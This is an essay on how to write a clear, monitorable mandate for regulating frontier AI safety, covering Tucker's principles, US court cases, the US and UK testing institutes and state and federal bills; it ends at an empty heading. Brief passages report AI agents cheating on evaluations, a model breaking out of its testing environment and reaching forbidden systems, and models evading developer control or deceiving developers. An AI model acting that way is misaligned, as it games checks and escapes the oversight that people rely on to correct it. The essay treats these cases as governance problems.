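# Can Frontier AI Safety Be Written as a Single, Clear, Monitorable Regulatory Mandate?

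## What it means for a mandate to be single, clear and monitorable

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. A small number of companies build them, and laws often identify them by the amount of computing power used to train them. Governments worry, among other things, about catastrophic risk, which is the risk of very large harm, for instance if a model helps someone make a biological weapon or escapes its developer's control. Laws differ on how large the harm must be to count as catastrophic. Several governments have set up public bodies to deal with this risk, and legislators elsewhere have proposed more.

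Setting up such a body delegates decisions from elected politicians to officials. The goals and duties that come with those decisions are the body's mandate. Beforehand, a legislature can settle what the body is for, what counts as harm, how much risk is tolerable and who will check the results. Officials then decide anything the legislature leaves open. For example, a regulator that lets a company release a model has decided that the remaining risk is tolerable, even if nobody voted on how much risk to accept.

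In *Unelected Power* (2018), Paul Tucker, a former Deputy Governor of the Bank of England, sets out in some detail what legislators owe the public before they delegate power. The book is mostly about central banks and financial regulators, but he means its principles to apply to government in general.

### Tucker's principles

Tucker writes about independent agencies, public bodies whose day-to-day decisions elected politicians cannot direct. He defines an agency's policymakers as independent if they control their own policy instruments, have secure jobs and do not depend on a yearly budget vote. Tucker thinks the need for expertise, the usual argument for such bodies, does not justify them, because a government can just as well pay experts to publish advice and leave the decision to a minister.

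Tucker's own case, in *Central Banking and the Rule of Law* (2020), rests on credible commitment. A politician may sincerely promise low inflation and still be tempted to let prices rise before an election. Unelected officials can resist that temptation longer, provided they care about their professional reputation and it depends on reaching the goal. Tucker draws this account of officials' motives from the economists Alesina and Tabellini.

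The mechanism therefore depends on a clear goal. If the goal is vague, nobody can tell whether an official has reached it, so the official keeps their independence but no longer faces reputational pressure. Tucker writes that "ostensibly committing to something vague or indeterminate is hardly commitment at all." His essay in The Regulatory Review, *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, states the test most concisely: "the objective set by the legislature had better be clear and monitorable."

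The economics blog Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints the full set of principles from the book. They start with seven criteria for whether to delegate at all. After wide public debate, a legislature should hand a policy to an independent agency only if:

1. legislators can specify the goal;
2. public preferences on the matter are fairly stable, and the social cost at stake is large;
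3. elected governments have trouble committing credibly to a settled policy;
4. there is good reason to expect the policy instruments to work, and experts outside the agency can judge them;
5. the agency will not have to make big choices about who gains and who loses, about society's values or about who holds political power;
6. the legislature's committees can oversee the agency's conduct and, separately, whether the whole arrangement works;
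7. the society can give officials the kind of esteem that binds them to the goal.

Tucker then sets out precepts for how to delegate, in five groups. The first, on purposes and powers, requires an objective that outsiders can monitor. If there are several objectives, they must be in "lexicographic" order, which means that a lower goal counts only so far as the higher one allows, just as the second letter affects dictionary order only between words that share the first. Legislators must also understand the objective they enact, and the public must be able to understand it in broad terms. The remaining groups cover procedure (for example, a voting committee with long, staggered terms), published principles for how the agency will use its discretion, enough transparency for legislators to judge both the agency and the regime, and rules for unforeseen emergencies.

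A legislature should give one agency several missions only if they are intrinsically connected, each would pass the criteria alone, and combining them gives materially better results. Each mission should then have its own objective and its own policy committee. Most members should sit on only one committee, while a few sit on all of them to share information. The reason, according to the slides for Tucker's lecture *Unelected Power* (2018), is that officials with several missions tend to favour the most salient one. His example is the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, under Alan Greenspan.

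Tucker wants the legislature to name a rate of inflation, define how to measure it and leave the means to the central bank. He calls this "a rule for the objective", and contrasts it with two alternatives. The legislature could enact a loose standard, such as price stability and full employment over the medium to long term, or it could fix the instrument by enacting a formula for the interest rate. He grants that a formula would leave officials less discretion, but he doubts that legislators could explain the equilibrium real interest rate on which most such formulas depend, though they could explain to a voter why low and stable inflation is good.

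An AI law that requires one particular test before release prescribes an instrument, and one that requires developers to act responsibly sets a loose standard. An objective in Tucker's sense would specify the outcome that the tests and responsible conduct are meant to produce.

### Four questions to ask of a mandate

The phrase "single, clear and monitorable" combines several properties, and a mandate can have some without the others. This section considers four questions separately.

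A legislature may give a regulator one goal, several ranked goals, or several goals of equal rank. According to Tucker's essay in The Regulatory Review, many independent regulators in the advanced democracies, perhaps most, have several vague objectives of equal rank.

**Is the harm defined?** American law empowers the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to act in "the public convenience, interest, or necessity". Tucker gives this as an example of vagueness. Almost anything could count as success or failure under that wording. A law on catastrophic risk can avoid this problem by stating which kinds of harm it covers and how large the harm must be.

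**Is there an acceptable risk level?** An acceptable risk level is the amount of remaining risk at which the regulator lets an activity go ahead. A legislature can define a catastrophe by an exact number of casualties without deciding whether a one in a thousand chance of it is tolerable. For financial stability, Tucker wants the objective framed as resilience, meaning that the financial system keeps its core services running under stress. He wants elected politicians to choose, or at least approve, how resilient the system should be. Money and Banking reports that one version of this would limit how often society should expect a crisis on the scale of the one in 2008.

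**Can outsiders check the result?** Inflation figures are published every month. Bank supervisors, by contrast, have insisted that they cannot publish the condition of an individual bank, so legislators learn how good the supervision was only after a bank has failed. Tucker calls this a "trust us" regime.

The last question is probably the hardest one for AI. If catastrophes are rare, as we hope, a year without one doesn't show whether the regulator was careful or just lucky. Money and Banking finds that the Federal Reserve's work on financial resilience is harder to monitor than its work on inflation, for three reasons that apply fairly well to AI. No law quantifies how much resilience the public wants, the relevant information is confidential and specific to particular firms, and much of the work takes place in closed meetings with foreign regulators. A body that inspects unreleased AI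 models would face the confidentiality problem from the start.

### Why goals without weights leave a choice of values

A weight is how much of one goal a regulator will give up for a unit of another. Suppose a regulator must both reduce the risk from frontier models and help the AI industry grow, and a company wants to release a model after four weeks of testing instead of twelve. The regulator's staff can estimate how much danger the shorter testing adds and how much business the longer testing would lose. Even if they all agree on both estimates, somebody still has to judge how much added danger is acceptable to avoid that loss, because no fact about the model settles it.

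If the legislature did not make that judgement, the regulator will. Two honest regulators applying the same law to the same evidence can then lawfully reach opposite decisions. Both are also hard to hold to account, because when one goal suffers, the regulator can defend the decision by saying it served the other.

Real mandates have this gap. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority has three operational objectives, which are to protect consumers, protect the integrity of the financial system and promote competition. Tucker observes that its mandate has "no weighting" for trading them off. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must protect investors, keep markets fair, orderly and efficient, and help companies to raise capital. Tucker noted in 2018 that the commission's new chair, a Trump appointee, planned to shift the emphasis towards raising capital, although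 Congress had not changed the law. A specific objective should limit how far politicians can steer policy through appointments in this way.

A reviewer of the book in The American Interest discusses one of Tucker's own cases, the Federal Housing Finance Agency. Congress created it in 2008 to oversee the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, under a single head whom the law protected from dismissal without cause. The agency had to extend home ownership, limit downside risks and protect the stability of the financial system. Easier mortgages help extend home ownership but endanger the other two goals, and every choice among the three moves money from some groups to others. The reviewer concludes that Congress passed this conflict to the agency without resolving it.

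Ranking the goals helps, but a ranking needs an acceptable level of risk at which the first goal counts as met. If safety comes first, the regulator may assist the industry only in ways that keep safety at the required level. If the first goal is instead to make risk as low as possible, there is nearly always one more precaution to take, and the regulator never reaches the second goal. Taken literally, that mandate would have the regulator refuse every release. Setting an acceptable level of risk still requires comparing danger with benefit, but legislators can do this once, in public and in advance, instead of leaving officials to do it case by case.

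A single goal has the same limit. If legislators remove industry growth from the mandate, officials are no longer allowed to trade safety against it. That constrains them, but it doesn't settle how safe is safe enough.

### The American test of an "intelligible principle"

American constitutional law requires much less than Tucker does. The Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress, and under the "nondelegation" doctrine Congress may not pass that power on. But it may give agencies discretion in carrying out a law if it supplies an "intelligible principle" for them to follow, a phrase from a 1928 Supreme Court decision.

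The Supreme Court's decision in *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001) showed how little this takes. The Clean Air Act instructs the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set limits on air pollutants at the level "requisite to protect the public health", with "an adequate margin of safety". In 1997 the agency revised its limits for ozone and fine particles, and companies and several states sued. They had a good point about ozone, which does some harm at any concentration above zero and so has no natural threshold at which to set the limit. A lower court agreed that the EPA had no principle for choosing a limit and had "failed to state intelligibly how much is too much".

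The Supreme Court reversed. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the majority that "requisite" means sufficient but not more than necessary, and that this was enough guidance. The Court had never demanded a "determinate criterion" for how much harm is too much. Scalia also rejected the lower court's suggestion that the EPA could save the law by adopting a narrower reading, reasoning that if Congress had left out the standard, an agency that supplied one would be exercising the very power it was not allowed to have.

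The four questions give a mixed result for this mandate. It has one goal. The Court held that the EPA may not consider the cost of compliance when it sets the limits, though states can consider cost later, when they decide how to meet them. The harm is only roughly defined. Anyone with the right instruments can check whether a city's air meets the limit. But Congress did not specify an acceptable level of risk, which was the most political part of the decision for a pollutant with no safe dose. Officials therefore still had to decide how much illness to accept, even with a single goal and cost excluded.

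The more recent case is the Supreme Court's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Telephone companies pay into a fund that subsidises service for rural and poor households, schools, libraries and rural hospitals, and the FCC sets the payments at whatever is "sufficient". The challengers wanted the law to include a numerical cap or rate. The Court rejected that demand by six votes to three. Justice Elena Kagan reasoned that "sufficient" sets a maximum as well as a minimum, just as a friend asked to order enough food for five people would not be following instructions if they ordered 500 pizzas.

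Kagan's argument against compulsory numbers is relevant to measurable targets for AI. Under the challengers' rule, a law letting the FCC collect any sum up to $5 trillion would have been upheld because it contained a figure. Anyone could check whether the FCC had kept to that cap, but the check would be uninformative because the cap is too high to constrain anyone. A number makes a mandate usefully monitorable only if it corresponds closely to what the legislature cares about.

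The legal test resembles Tucker's in one respect, because the Court asks whether Congress made clear the general policy and the boundaries of the agency's power, and whether courts and the public can tell if the agency has followed the law. But this checks only legality, while Tucker's test is also supposed to expose an agency that stays within its boundaries for years and achieves nothing. The two tests differ completely on conflicting goals. In *Whitman* the Court cited with approval a wartime law that let officials fix prices to serve purposes "in some respects conflicting". In the 2025 case it saw no constitutional problem if the FCC had to choose between larger subsidies and more recipients.

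The Court has struck down only two statutes under the doctrine, both in 1935. One gave the president no guidance on when to ban shipments of oil, and the other let him approve codes of "fair competition" for the whole economy. The Harvard Law Review, commenting on *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), called the doctrine "remarkably lax". A commentator in the Yale Journal on Regulation suggested that it survives because nobody has found a workable replacement or, more likely, because the Court has dealt with its worries by other means. Judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. They also presume that Congress did not hand over a question of great economic or political significance unless it did so clearly. If an American AI regulator had a vague mandate, a court would therefore be more likely to read its powers narrowly than to strike down the law.

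Tucker wants a stricter nondelegation rule for independent agencies alone, so that long-term trade-offs are left to politicians. American law has since reduced the agencies' independence instead. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (June 2026), the Supreme Court held that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will because they exercise executive power. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably dismiss members of dozens of similar commissions at will too. In a separate case on the same day, however, the Court upheld the job protection of Federal Reserve governors, citing the bank's distinct history.

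A new federal AI regulator that writes rules and punishes companies would therefore almost certainly lack the job security that Tucker thinks necessary. One could easily conclude from the SEC example that this makes a clear mandate more important in America now, though one might also think it matters less because an elected president answers for the agency's choices. If a president can replace the officials at any time, an unstated weight can change with every election or sooner, and a clear objective at least lets the public see that it has changed.

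### When politicians cannot agree on a goal

An obvious objection is that legislatures seldom set clear goals and have lasting reasons not to. A vague law is easier to pass because members who want safety and members who want a strong domestic industry can vote for the same bill if it mentions both, and each side can hope the agency will later favor its goal. Tucker himself writes in The Regulatory Review that Congress has powerful incentives to delegate without clear objectives. The reviewer in The American Interest calls his criteria "demanding and perhaps rarely satisfied".

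Precise goals also go out of date. The subsidy law in the 2025 case describes an "evolving" level of service. In her opinion for the Supreme Court, Kagan defends that word on the ground that the programme would be obsolete by now if Congress had promised a landline in every home. AI changes faster than telephones did. This is a stronger reason to avoid fixing the instrument than to avoid fixing the objective, because a particular test can become outdated in a way that a harm such as mass death does not.

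Tucker accepts the main objection. He argues that where politicians cannot agree on a goal, they should keep deciding the matter themselves, with experts advising them in public, rather than give it to an independent agency. Nobody seriously opposes preventing financial crises, so a legislature can commit to that goal. People disagree about the aim of environmental policy, so he thinks it should stay under political control. In his slides, he calls it a missed opportunity when a field that could meet his principles stays with politicians. He calls it "sensible" to leave a field with politicians when it cannot meet them, and says an independent agency in charge of such a field has a legitimacy problem that redesign cannot fix.

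Frontier AI falls between Tucker's two examples, financial stability and environmental policy. Preventing a catastrophe looks like financial stability, because nobody opposes the aim. Deciding how much speed, profit or military advantage to give up to make a catastrophe less likely looks much more like environmental policy. Tucker would then advise legislators to settle that trade-off before delegating catastrophe prevention, and to leave competitiveness and national security with ministers.

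That is consistent, but it would leave those decisions with ministers, whose short horizons made delegation attractive. They may be under most pressure to relax the rules when a domestic company is about to fall behind a foreign one. There is also no neutral way to sort the technical questions from the political ones. Tucker concedes that "what counts as politics can be determined only through politics itself", so a legislature would have to argue even about which parts of AI safety it was entitled to hand over.

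## Government AI testing institutes in the United States and Britain

In November 2023 the United States and Britain each announced a government AI Safety Institute to test frontier models. Neither institute can license a model, fine a developer or forbid a release. Companies give them access voluntarily, and politicians can direct their staff. In Tucker's terms they are advisers, not independent agencies. Their goals still matter, because a small institute has to choose which models to test, which dangers to look for and how much to tell the public.

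### Three names for the American institute

The American institute belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement laboratory of the Department of Commerce. At the institute's launch, the department asked it to help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models, develop standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and provide environments where researchers could study emerging risks. In May 2024 the institute published its own goals, which were to advance the science of AI safety, spread good practice and support organisations working on the subject. Its scope included dangers to national security, public safety and individual rights.

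That mandate had a single but very broad theme. It set no threshold for harm and no acceptable level of risk, and an outsider could hardly have checked whether the institute had advanced the science far enough. It also had no basis in statute, so the next administration could replace it by announcement.

The next administration did so on 3 June 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" in the name of national security and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", although the institute had never had the power to limit anybody. The statement gave the center six tasks:

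1. write guidelines on measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry to develop voluntary standards;
2. make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests for capabilities that might threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons;
3. assess what American and adversary systems can do, how widely people use foreign systems, and the state of international competition;
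4. look for security flaws and hostile foreign influence in adversaries' systems, including hidden backdoors;
5. work with the defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies on methods and tests;
6. represent American interests abroad, to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and secure American dominance of international standards.

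The first, second and fifth tasks continue work the old institute started. The third, fourth and sixth are largely new and concern rivalry with other countries. The list does not contain the word "safety" or mention individual rights. The word "demonstrable" narrows the center's work further. For example, a developer's loss of control over a future model is hard to demonstrate in advance, so the center could reasonably leave it for later, though the wording does not forbid work on it.

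The sixth task is a promotional goal, and it conflicts with the second. Suppose the center finds that an American model gives substantial help to someone making a biological weapon. Publishing that finding would warn the public, but it would also give foreign governments a strong argument for regulating American models. The word "unnecessary" could resolve this conflict, since a rule against a proven danger is necessary, but the center would have to judge what is necessary while under instructions to resist such rules. Carvao (2025) interpreted the new name as a shift from long-term risk reduction and public accountability to innovation, speed and competitiveness "above all". The task list is better evidence for the shift than for "above all", because it doesn't rank the tasks and it keeps the tests for weapons risks.

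The center's officials have described its priorities differently from the official list of six tasks. In slides for an outside advisory committee in March 2026, NIST (2026) gave CAISI five "focus areas". The first was to support the adoption of AI throughout the American economy, and the second was to shape the international environment in favour of American AI. Tracking competition with China came third, secure deployment fourth and protecting American AI from adversaries fifth. Testing models for national security risks was not a focus area, though later slides describe that testing at some length, including a task force of federal agencies that CAISI chairs. The order may mean little, but nobody had amended the six tasks, and an official reading them alone could not have predicted that adoption would come first.

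The third name followed an order that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the order as replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that federal agencies must use the new term in official communications. This is probably why CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Innovation now comes before standards in the name, but the center's tasks barely changed. Its web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists the same six tasks in the same order, with "SI" in place of "AI".

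### No permanent leader, fewer reports and a line to the White House

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November, says that the government hired a director for the center in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has also served as acting director since then. The center's budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials said anonymously that center officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

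Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that about six months before October, Lutnick invited two White House officials, science adviser Michael Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, to manage the center jointly with him. The administration then planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

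The center has largely stopped releasing reports on how particular models perform, but the Associated Press's report that it "has stopped publishing its research" is too broad. On 24 November the center released a draft for public comment, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where "uplift" means how much a model improves a person's ability to do something, such as making a weapon. In June, Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, relayed that the administration had told the center to stop publishing on the capabilities of leading models. Members of Congress began asking about the halt in model reports in August. The center has since made at least one exception, publishing an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, several days after Hsiao's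 article.

The mandate may explain some of this. The exception for a Chinese model fits that explanation fairly well, because a report on a Chinese model's flaws serves both security and competition, while a report on an American model's flaws serves security but somewhat undermines the competition goal. Secrecy about dangerous capabilities could also explain it, and outsiders can't easily tell which explanation is right.

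The rest is mostly staffing and politics. The center has had the same six tasks since June 2025. Under them it published an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 in 2026 and then cut back, so the tasks alone cannot explain the change. They also don't explain why a director lasted days, or why the United States, which has most of the leading developers, spends an eighth of what Britain does.

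The mandate contained no duty to publish and no protection for the director, so the administration could stop the reports without breaking or changing any rule. A single, clear goal would not have helped much if it had also been based on a press statement. A legal duty to publish would have helped, because Congress could then have pointed to a breach instead of asking for reasons.

Critics told the Associated Press that the White House's role could lead officials to soften findings that embarrass the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring the center more influence and money. Both could be right. But that closeness makes the center a poorer check on the administration's own choices, especially since Trump has put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of coordinating federal AI work, with the stated aim of maintaining American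 leadership.

Who directs the testing also matters because, according to Reuters, the center has a role in the administration's framework for testing frontier models before deployment. The White House finalised this voluntary framework in August 2026 but, as CBS News reported on 10 September, did not release it. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government later declined to produce key documents about the framework, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them under the Freedom of Information Act. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system and notes that outsiders do not know which models it covers. If Conner is right about how it works in practice, officials are already deciding how much risk is acceptable for a release, using a standard the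 public cannot read.

### H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act

A House bill sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would establish the center in statute for the first time. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), a replacement text dated 22 June, would create a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" within NIST. The center would measure risks from AI systems, including risks to national and economic security; support the exchange of information between government and outsiders to help reduce those risks; and support activities "to ensure continued leadership in the United States" in AI research, development and evaluation. The FRONTIER Act, a separate proposal, would create a new office.

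The text does not rank these activities or define the harm. "Economic security" could mean protection from an AI-assisted attack on the banks or from losing the AI market to China, and the center's staff would do quite different work under each reading. The director would have 180 days to define which AI systems the law covers, and could take any other action he or she thought necessary for the three activities.

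The center would face a trade-off between safety and growth when dividing its budget and staff. It could not make that trade-off by approving products, because H.R. 9363 gives the director no "regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority". The bill authorises $20 million a year and allows the center to hire at most 15 technical experts under special pay rules. If five of them spent a spring comparing Chinese and American models, they could not spend that time testing whether a new American model could help with biological weapons. Both jobs would be lawful, and the bill does not specify how the director should divide the staff between them.

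Congress would learn about the division afterwards, through an annual report from the Secretary of Commerce to two committees. The report would have to include "any goals, priorities, and metrics" for guiding and evaluating the center's activities. This provision is useful, and Congress could build on it, but it lets the center choose its own goals and then inform the legislature, which reverses the way delegation is supposed to work. Because of the word "any", a report that listed no metrics would probably comply. The report would also have to compare American systems with those of foreign adversaries and describe new capabilities that affect national or economic security. Legislators would therefore get facts about both the AI race and the dangers, but no standard for judging the center's performance on either.

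Under the bill, the director "may" publish an evaluation but would not have to, so the bill would not have prevented the silence of 2026. Information that a company provides would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and the center could make it public only with the company's consent. No federal, state, local or tribal government could use that information to regulate the company's related activity. Developers would understandably want this protection before handing over an unreleased model, but if a company revealed a serious danger to the government, regulators would have to establish it again from other evidence.

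The bill improves on the six tasks in some respects. It omits the instruction to resist foreign regulation, although a director might try to justify such work under "continued leadership". It would give the director a place in any White House process on AI policy and the right to send assessments directly to the National Security Council. It would also expire after five years, forcing Congress to reconsider the arrangement. However, the director would have no fixed term and no protection from dismissal.

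The committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Members very probably voted on the 22 June text, since Roll Call reports the same new name for the center and the same $20 million figure. Obernolte offered one amendment to raise the funding to $100 million, calling the lower figure "insufficient", and another to lift the cap on experts. He withdrew both, saying that the right figures would be clearer once the bill was ready for the House floor. The bill still needs to pass both chambers and receive the president's signature. If that does not happen before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

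Members may have been unanimous partly because the text is vague about risk and leadership. But they may simply have agreed that the center should exist, and few people have a reason to object to a bill with no powers over industry.

### Britain's institute

The British institute began with an odder and in some ways better goal. In 2023 the government said the institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. It would test advanced systems, carry out basic safety research and share information, but it would not be a regulator. Outsiders could in principle check its success by listing the dangerous capabilities that appeared in a given year and seeing which of them the institute had warned about. The government never published such a measure.

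In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry. Kyle also said the institute's work would not change, which is partly true. It still researches whether people can control advanced AI, and in July 2025 it launched an international fund for alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers intend.

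Both countries replaced the word "safety" in their institutes' names within four months of each other, and both dropped subjects that divide voters, such as bias. The narrower scope arguably makes a mandate clearer, since almost everyone opposes biological weapons. Kyle presented the British change as part of a plan for economic growth, but unlike the American government, he did not tell the institute to track its country's competitive position or to argue against other countries' laws. The British institute does belong to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which is also responsible for growing the AI industry. Britain therefore also has a conflict between testing AI and promoting it, but the minister has to deal with that conflict before the testers do, and answers to Parliament for it.

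The British institute's legal basis is as weak as CAISI's. No act of Parliament created it, and it is part of a government department, so a minister can change its goals in a speech, as Kyle did. In November 2024 he said he would legislate to put the institute at arm's length from ministers, but by the end of 2025 the government had introduced no bill. The institute has a larger budget than CAISI and publishes more steadily because ministers have so far wanted it to, not because its legal mandate is stronger. This is some evidence that political support matters more to a young body than the wording of its mandate.

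### The case for leaving the mandate loose

Defenders of flexible mandates can point out that the science of AI testing is unsettled. The American government's guidance on measuring uplift, one of the main dangers it tests for, is still a draft, open for comment until 22 February 2027. CAISI's own research also shows that fixed tests can easily mislead. CAISI reported in its March slides that AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, attempt to cheat on standardised evaluations to raise their scores. It also reported that security benchmarks often overestimate how well a model resists an attacker who adapts, so it built a system that keeps searching for better attacks. If Congress had written a 2023 benchmark into law as CAISI's target, the center might now be producing reassuring scores that were poor evidence of safety.

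This is a good argument against fixing the tests, and a fairly good one against fixing a numerical level of risk before anyone can estimate it. It has no bearing on whether the center should also promote American leadership, which is a question of values. Legislators could leave the methods open and still give the center one task, such as finding out how far frontier models can contribute to a list of named harms and publishing the results, except for details that would help an attacker. This would not set a target for safety, but outsiders could see whether the center was pursuing the task.

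A better argument for mixing the goals is that it may help the institutes get access to models, which companies can refuse. CAISI's agreements with three frontier developers gave it privileged access to models before and after release and waived the usual terms of service so that its staff could try to break the safeguards. Developers may grant this more readily to a body that calls itself industry's "primary point of contact" than to one that only looks for faults. OpenAI asked policymakers to give the center more money and support, which suggests that at least one developer finds it useful. But a tester who needs a company's goodwill has a reason to be lenient. Neither institute has a legal right to test models, which would remove that dependence.

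## American frontier AI laws and the FRONTIER Act

No US federal law yet specifies how safe a frontier model must be, but California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A safety framework is a document explaining how a developer looks for dangerous abilities in its models and what it will do if it finds them.

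### Disclosure laws in three states

California's SB 53 came first, in September 2025. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a framework for managing these risks and follow it.

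The state's Office of Emergency Services receives reports of serious incidents and regular summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally, but the law gives the office no power to inspect a model. The Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 sets no acceptable risk level. Each large developer must describe its own thresholds, so a developer could comply by publishing lax ones and keeping to them.

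As passed by the legislature in June 2025, New York's RAISE Act forbade a developer to release a frontier model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in damage. It was the only clause in which legislators tried to set a limit on the risk itself. "Unreasonable" is vague, but courts have long experience with the word from negligence cases. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it, and the amended law has no such prohibition.

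Most of the amended text follows California's law, including the threshold of more than 50 deaths or injuries, which covers more cases than the original threshold of 100. The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. But New York added a dedicated office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers, and it kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, where California allows 15 days. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

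Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026, shortly before the first draft of a federal bill appeared, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The bill's sponsors later described all three state laws as "closely related". Laws of this type let each developer decide how much risk to accept.

The states considered stronger laws. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), found that the most demanding state bills failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice passed. New York's amendments fit that pattern. So does California's SB 1047, which would also have forbidden releases at unreasonable risk and which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

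### Are reporting duties easy to monitor?

The state laws leave the level of safety to developers. This makes some of their requirements easy to monitor, but not all. Anyone can check online whether a company has published a framework, and the authorities can check whether a report arrived on time.

Other duties in the same laws are much harder to check. To know whether a company followed its framework, somebody has to see what happened inside the company, and if the framework promises "appropriate" safeguards, even full access may not show whether the company kept that promise. A missing incident report could mean that there was no incident or that the company didn't report one. Whistleblowers are probably the state's best source of information about compliance with these duties, and SB 53 protects them.

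The wording of the reporting duty also affects which incidents developers must report. In July 2026 Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, said that an advanced AI system had just broken out of its developer's testing environment and reached systems it was never supposed to touch. California requires developers to report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, so a similar breakout that hurt nobody might go unreported there unless the model had deceived its developer in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

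These duties are easy to monitor where they concern a document or a deadline. Leaving the level of safety open doesn't make a duty easy to monitor, since a vague framework also leaves it open and is hard to check. A legislature can set a strict level that is easy to monitor, as with a speed limit. The state laws do prevent a developer from lowering its standards in secret, because it has to publish a changed framework. The public can see the change, but officials have no legal standard for objecting to it.

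Some of this depends on how officials apply the laws, although even good implementation cannot make a disclosure law require more than disclosure. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects California's choices in implementing SB 53 to affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

### What the FRONTIER Act counts as a catastrophe

The FRONTIER Act goes further by defining acceptable risk. Representative Jay Obernolte, who also sponsored H.R. 9363, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and two more members from each party. Its bill number is H.R. 9925, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

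The U.S. House of Representatives' bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), takes its definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word from California's, including the figures of 50 people and $1 billion. It adds cyber weapons to the list of weapons and covers any assistance that "is not publicly available", whereas California requires expert-level assistance. It excludes harm from information that was easily available elsewhere, lawful activity by the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage.

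This definition is fairly clear but narrow. If criminals used a model for a thousand separate frauds of $5 million each, the total loss would be $5 billion, but no single incident would come near the threshold, so the Act does not cover the risk of those frauds. It also does not cover gradual harms such as mass unemployment. Legislators may well want other laws for those.

The bill places duties on developers in three tiers:

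| Tier | Who is in it, measured over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Also publish and follow a framework; hire a yearly auditor to check compliance with it |
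| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Also hire a licensed private body to judge whether the risk is acceptable |

The incident duty is broader than California's because it covers any loss of control, whether or not anyone is injured. But only the top tier faces a judgement about acceptable risk. A company that had spent $9 billion on AI development would fall below that tier, so it would have to follow its own framework, but no outsider would have to decide whether the framework was good enough.

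The bill lets officials narrow these tiers by raising the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but does not let them widen the tiers by lowering those thresholds. It also tells officials to take account of advances in algorithmic efficiency. Those advances let developers build dangerous models with less computing power, which is a reason to lower the computing power threshold.

### Benefits inside the definition of acceptable risk

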